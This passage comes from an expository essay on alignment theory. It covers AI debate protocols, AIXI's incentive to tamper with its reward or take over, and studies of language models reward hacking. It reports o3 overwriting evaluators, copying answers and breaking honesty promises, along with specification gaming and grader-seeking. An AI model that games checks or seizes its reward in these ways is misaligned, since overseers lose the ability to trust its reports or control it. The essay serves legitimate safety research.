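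To estimate how much debate could extend the range of questions a judge can answer, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time program and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can answer the questions in P, which are those that a program can answer in polynomial time. A judge who checks one AI system's answer can answer those in NP, and when the number of exchanges is fixed, each additional exchange adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

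Counting prime numbers shows how the judge can settle a large question with little work. Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue for about 1,000 rounds until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the correct total at the start.

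Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Their proposal depended on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, debaters chose which pixels to show an image classifier acting as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

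### When the honest debater can't find the lie

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the error. An unlimited debater can find out by counting the primes, but a real one may have no feasible way to do so. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Suppose Alice claims that x is prime when it is really the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x has factors without revealing what they are. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to say which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked into ten smaller ones. By the time they reach a single number, his chance of having found a factor is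 about 2 in x. Alice can use this strategy without knowing the factors herself.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. Suppose a person could check the argument in T steps, some of which require human judgement. Alice writes down every step, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. The honest debater needs little more than T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

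The result requires debaters that can accurately predict human judgements, and an argument short enough for a person to check in full, given enough time. The second requirement rules out the enormous arguments that allowed debate to solve problems in PSPACE.

Human judgements also vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version for judges who give each answer with some probability. For example, Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because she expects three quarters of people to find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has a serious flaw, and the protocol compares their answers with her prediction.

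This version works only for arguments in which small errors don't accumulate. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion must change by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million human judgements for one disputed step, although a tighter analysis might reduce this number.

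### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Writing everything out takes a lot of work. A programming assistant, for example, would have to document why every part of its code works before anyone raised an objection. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking up claims step by step but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that part in turn. She earns a reward if later estimates, or the human judgement at the end, move in the direction she named.

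In the factoring example, suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob answers that one claim is false and each is equally likely to be it, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and the overall claim no chance. Suppose Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low. If human judgement settled the dispute at once, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She can come out ahead on average only if she knows something about where the error is that Bob's probabilities leave out.

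The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice can secure a positive average reward against any Bob if she can answer every part of her argument correctly and the argument is *stable*. Second, for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can limit her average reward over the questions asked without using vastly more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. A mathematical proof with q steps is far less stable. If one step is wrong and is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a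 1/q chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is at least q. The protocol can't distinguish a correct proof of this kind from an obfuscated one, so it may reject the correct proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims by computer and reserving debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The original 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

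Even the corrected theorem is some way from a training method. Bob's computation includes a factor of q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts at each step. This factor is 128 with two parts and about 10 billion with ten. The protocol saves the most when ρ is much smaller than q, which favours dividing claims into many parts, but more parts also increase Bob's computation. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy, because its construction needs the true answers at every step, which would take exponential computation. The finished strategy takes little computation to run, and the hope is that ordinary training would find something as good.

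### Checking a single AI system

Debate also requires two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) thought these assumptions might be unrealistic and looked for ways to check a single system. No method can do this efficiently for every computation that relies on human judgement, because some results depend on every judgement being right, and the person checking them has to verify them all.

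One set of protocols therefore covers only computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. The checker can then test a random sample of the judgements. If more than 1% are false, for instance, 500 random checks will miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time. Most of the mathematics ensures that the AI system can't change its account of which questions it asked after seeing what the checker wants to inspect.

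Some of their protocols work only because the AI system has limited computing power. They use cryptography that a cheating system couldn't break in polynomial time but could break with unlimited computation. Anyone who assumed the AI system had unlimited computing power would wrongly dismiss these protocols.

### The unbounded models behind the limited ones

Defenders of unbounded analysis can reply that most of these theories began with an unbounded model. Kosoy starts from AIXI, and the later debate protocols grew out of the 2018 one, whose debaters had unlimited computing power. The proof for prover-estimator debate also uses unlimited computation to construct a limited debater. Even Russell and Subramanian thought that John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, was probably right in the field's early years to put what machines could do in principle ahead of what they could do in practice.

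The history supports using an unbounded model as a first draft, but gives less support to using one to decide which problems are hard. Russell and Subramanian suspected, without proof, that simple designs which work in principle may be poor starting points for finding the best program on a real machine. The obfuscated arguments problem doesn't appear in the 2018 analysis, because an unlimited Bob can always find the factor. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it emerged in empirical work on debate.

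Under Wentworth's rule, obfuscated arguments would count as an easy problem, since enough computation fixes them. But faster computers help both debaters. When Bob gets one, Alice can choose a longer number with almost no extra work, and Bob again can't find the answer using known methods of factoring.

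## What trained AI systems show about the method

Empirical work on debate exposed a problem that unbounded analysis had missed, and researchers can also test the method's other results against trained AI systems. The test is most direct for AIXI, because theorists described how AIXI would fail more than a decade before language models began to fail in a similar way.

### Why AIXI would interfere with its reward

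If AIXI can raise its reward without doing the task, nothing in its formula favours doing the task.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent and can replace whatever the agent would have observed. At each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box. An agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1 can therefore program the box to show it a reward of 1 forever.

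The agent first has to believe that it has such a box. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it.

1. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because it delivers a reward of 1 if it exists.
2. Not using the box is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box.
3. So the agent uses the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r).

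With an average honest reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. With an honest reward of 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to become this confident and that the rest of the world can't read the box's program. Ring and Orseau presented most of their claims as arguments, not full proofs. They found that an agent rewarded for predicting its inputs would also use the box, to feed itself predictable inputs. A knowledge-seeking agent would not use it consistently, because the box gives it no information about the outside world. They also considered an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, since it has to stay intact to keep its reward at 1.

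*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) considers one of AIXI's hypotheses, that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. The paper concludes that if this is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it. If some plan would then let AIXI take over the world and control the key for good, AIXI would find the plan and carry it out.

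Cohen and colleagues also designed a variant to avoid this. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only its reward in the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so any effect the agent has on the outside world comes too late to change that reward. They proved that this agent learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor and, under a further assumption, that it learns that influencing the outside world brings no reward. The agent is much too slow to run, but it shows that the failure comes from long-term planning and access to the reward, not from unlimited computation itself.

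*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extended the argument to agents that learn their goal from observations. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

All this assumes that the agent pursues reward. AIXI does so by definition, but a neural network may not. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and a network that pursues only wins at chess can earn as much reward for chess as one that pursues the reward itself. Michael Cohen answered this objection in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He imagined an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it has to work out what produces the score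 and then do that. Cohen expected an agent that had found this strategy to try it elsewhere too. His example shows that a versatile agent must be able to pursue a score, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would pursue its score everywhere.

### Language models that cheat on tests

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives examples from OpenAI's model o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system, returned it, and kept the system from timing the work properly. On another task, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success.

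METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. On one task from another set, o3 did it in every run. METR suggested that this was partly because the model could read the whole scoring function there.

Reinforcement learning seems to make such behaviour more common. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, an email assistant could hide a message recommending a better assistant. In another, a sales agent could meet its quota by recording an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others,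 perhaps because so much of the training involved code.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a larger difference between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tests in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

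More capable models don't reliably cheat more. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with no clear link to capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 scenarios. Two of the strongest models available were among those that cheated least, GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In the same study, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, as Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports.

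*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling these percentages, because the term covers several mechanisms, including exploiting visible test cases and tampering with the software that runs the test. The way cheating is counted can also change a result. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate of the length of task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

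In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models would look for an answer that wasn't there. He chose 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, removed every trace of the solutions and blocked access to the internet. Nearly every model still searched for a leaked answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, and he doesn't regard it as a sign of intelligence.

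### How closely this matches the prediction

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the delusion box. Two small language models did a task and then graded their own answers. In one version of the training, the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward depended on the true quality of the answer.

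When Llama-3.1-8B summarized news articles and its own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model that received external grades reached about 0.20 on both. Models that graded themselves for no reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, but the inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when models judged whether a film review was positive, a task with a clearer right answer. Mistral-7B still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

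This reproduces the main incentive in Ring and Orseau's argument. But Africa and Ting gave the models direct control of the reward throughout 500 rounds of training, so the models didn't have to discover a way to control their reward or make a plan to keep that control.

When o3 replaced the evaluator, it worked out how to tamper by itself. But METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, and takes the cheating as evidence of something o3 learned in training, where it was rewarded. It may have learned to want high scores, or only a habit of looking for shortcuts, which requires no belief about where reward comes from.

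The models in these studies also acted on a smaller scale. They exploited the test in front of them, and none of the studies reports a model trying to secure its reward for the long term, as AIXI would. Most of the tests last for only one task, so the models' position is closer to that of Cohen's agent in the sealed room. In Thaman's experiments, simple precautions such as removing access to files that contained answers reduced the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate, but an agent with AIXI's abilities would look for another exploit.

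Unbounded analysis therefore predicted the direction of the failure better than its form. People also had other grounds for predicting the direction, since they had already seen much simpler programs exploit badly designed scores. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that, if rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, will learn to drive in circles. A designer could blame each such case on a careless rule, but the analysis of AIXI added a reason to expect the problem to persist under a careful one, because a sufficiently capable agent could attack the process that delivers the reward.

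### Whether language models have learned human values

Language models predict many moral judgements well. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95.

Later that year the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that such results undercut what MIRI's writers had said about human values. They had long said that a major obstacle was that nobody could write down a function that ranks outcomes the way people would. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes. Its owner asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building and hurls her out, because any short description of the wish leaves out something that matters.

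Barnett pointed out that if you ask GPT-4 whether this is what the owner wanted, it will answer no. It will also judge cases that nobody thought to list, about as well as an ordinary person. People therefore have a usable approximation to the missing function, which they can question and check, before anyone has built a superintelligence. Barnett concluded that this part of alignment had turned out easier than MIRI expected. He accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 would act on them.

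Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread the earlier work. In their view, the hard part had always been making an AI system pursue what people value, even if it understood those values well. Yudkowsky had given a related reason for pessimism in 2022. Developers can collect people's judgements only about situations that fairly weak systems produce, but the result would have to hold for options that only a dangerously capable system could create. Such a system could also deceive the people giving the judgements.

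Part of this dispute is about how to read old essays. It has less effect on the problems that came from unbounded analysis, because Wentworth and Christiano both took good prediction for granted. They would have expected a language model to predict people's moral judgements. However, Barnett's argument counts against anyone who thought people would have no workable description of human values until somebody had solved these problems in principle.

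His evidence also favours Armstrong's more optimistic scenario, in which an AI needs only a few labelled examples to tell preferences from biases. A language model can usually recognize that a chess player who loses a queen by accident has blundered, and that one who loses to a child on purpose is being kind. This is consistent with the theorems about inferring goals from behaviour, because human writing contains many of the assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply.

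Newer evidence mostly supports MIRI's distinction between knowing and acting. After o3 planned to copy the scoring system's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat had almost no effect on another task, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the work as helping scientists with real research. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating similarly.

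Models identify their own cheating as wrong less reliably than the ten-out-of-ten result suggests. On some other tasks, o3 consistently considered its cheating acceptable. The Decoder reports that models in the AI Security Institute's experiments described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% suggests that developers can now make a model act on this knowledge far more often, at least in Gray Swan's scenarios. But a low rate doesn't show why the model behaved well. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A model might also behave well because it predicts that its scorer will reward good behaviour.

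### Learning a goal that only fits the training data

AIXI doesn't have to learn its goal, because its formula defines the goal as reward. A neural network has no such formula. Training leaves it with some tendency that was rewarded, and it then acts on that tendency in situations its developers never tested. If two goals led to the same behaviour in training, the network may have learned the wrong one, a problem researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

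In the standard example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game skilfully, but it had learned to run to the right.

Language models can confuse two goals in a similar way. One is to do what developers want, and the other is to do whatever the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model in training, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both goals produce the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader:

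1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They wrote a second collection in which the two preferences were reversed.
3. They trained one copy of the same model on each collection. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, so the model couldn't simply imitate an AI that obeyed one of them.
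4. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

After reading the first collection, a model that followed only the leadership's wishes would break its promise less often, while one that followed the grader would break it more often.

The researchers tested two versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The model often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

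Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. To check the method, they trained models to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right authority each time. They don't claim the results hold for other kinds of work, and they couldn't rule out that some difference between the documents made one authority more persuasive.

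The experiment also bears on whether trained systems pursue reward. Changing what the late version of o3 believed about the grader changed what it did, so it wasn't just repeating a habit. This behavior is closer to Cohen's picture of an agent that works out where reward comes from, though the experiment doesn't show that o3 wanted to seize control of the grader.

### Which data would correct the goal

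Whether goal misgeneralisation counts as easy under Wentworth's rule depends on which data a researcher assumes.

A million more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have helped Langosco's agent, because it could earn full reward in all of them by aiming for either the coin or the right-hand end. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent earns the reward only by reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that including even a small share of such levels made the failure much less common.

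Training on more varied data may not fix a model that seeks the grader's approval. If the grader is always right, the model's behaviour earns full reward in every example, however varied the examples are. If the grader is sometimes wrong, training rewards the model for agreeing with the mistakes, and a model that does what developers want scores worse. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more varied data would be enough. Christiano and his colleagues had described the same difficulty in theory, using the two reporters in their vault example.

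Examples of correct behaviour when nobody is grading would separate the two goals. But a training example normally comes with a grade, so developers can provide such examples only if the model doesn't realize that they are grading it, and keeping it unaware is getting harder. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned.

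Taken literally, unlimited data would include the correct action in every situation the system will face. A system that matched all of this data would behave well whatever its goal was, so a theorist who assumed such data would never encounter the problem. Unlimited computation can also hide the problem. An ideal Bayesian learner would keep both goals as hypotheses, and its designer could have it ask people which one they meant. Ordinary training includes no such step, so the network may act on one goal without any sign that another fitted equally well.

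### How MIRI judged its own research

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the mostly private research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2022 Bensinger wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to become MIRI's focus. Some of MIRI's researchers were still working on its older programmes.

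Their complaint was mainly about speed. According to Bensinger, they thought the work was still producing results, but too slowly to matter before someone built AI as capable as people. He also defended the reasons for the work. MIRI hoped that logical induction and its research on decision theory, which were never meant as blueprints for a safe AI, would reveal simple principles behind general problem-solving, so that developers could choose designs they understood.

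In January 2024 MIRI made policy its first priority, public communication its second and research its third. It now considered alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time without a slowdown in AI development. That year it also stopped supporting its agent foundations team, whose theoretical work had grown out of unbounded analysis.

This history is weak evidence about whether MIRI chose the right problems, because the right problems may still be too hard to solve in time. It is stronger evidence against relying on the method when time is short. MIRI's plan to start early on neglected questions could work only if theory stayed ahead of engineering.

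In 2022, Kosoy still expected researchers to learn a great deal about alignment before anyone knew how to build general AI, partly by assuming that algorithms with certain useful properties exist and asking how to build something safe from them. Bensinger, however, warned against research that relies on several convenient assumptions at once. Unlimited computation is also a convenient assumption, but using it to find unsolved problems is less dangerous than proposing a solution that depends on it.
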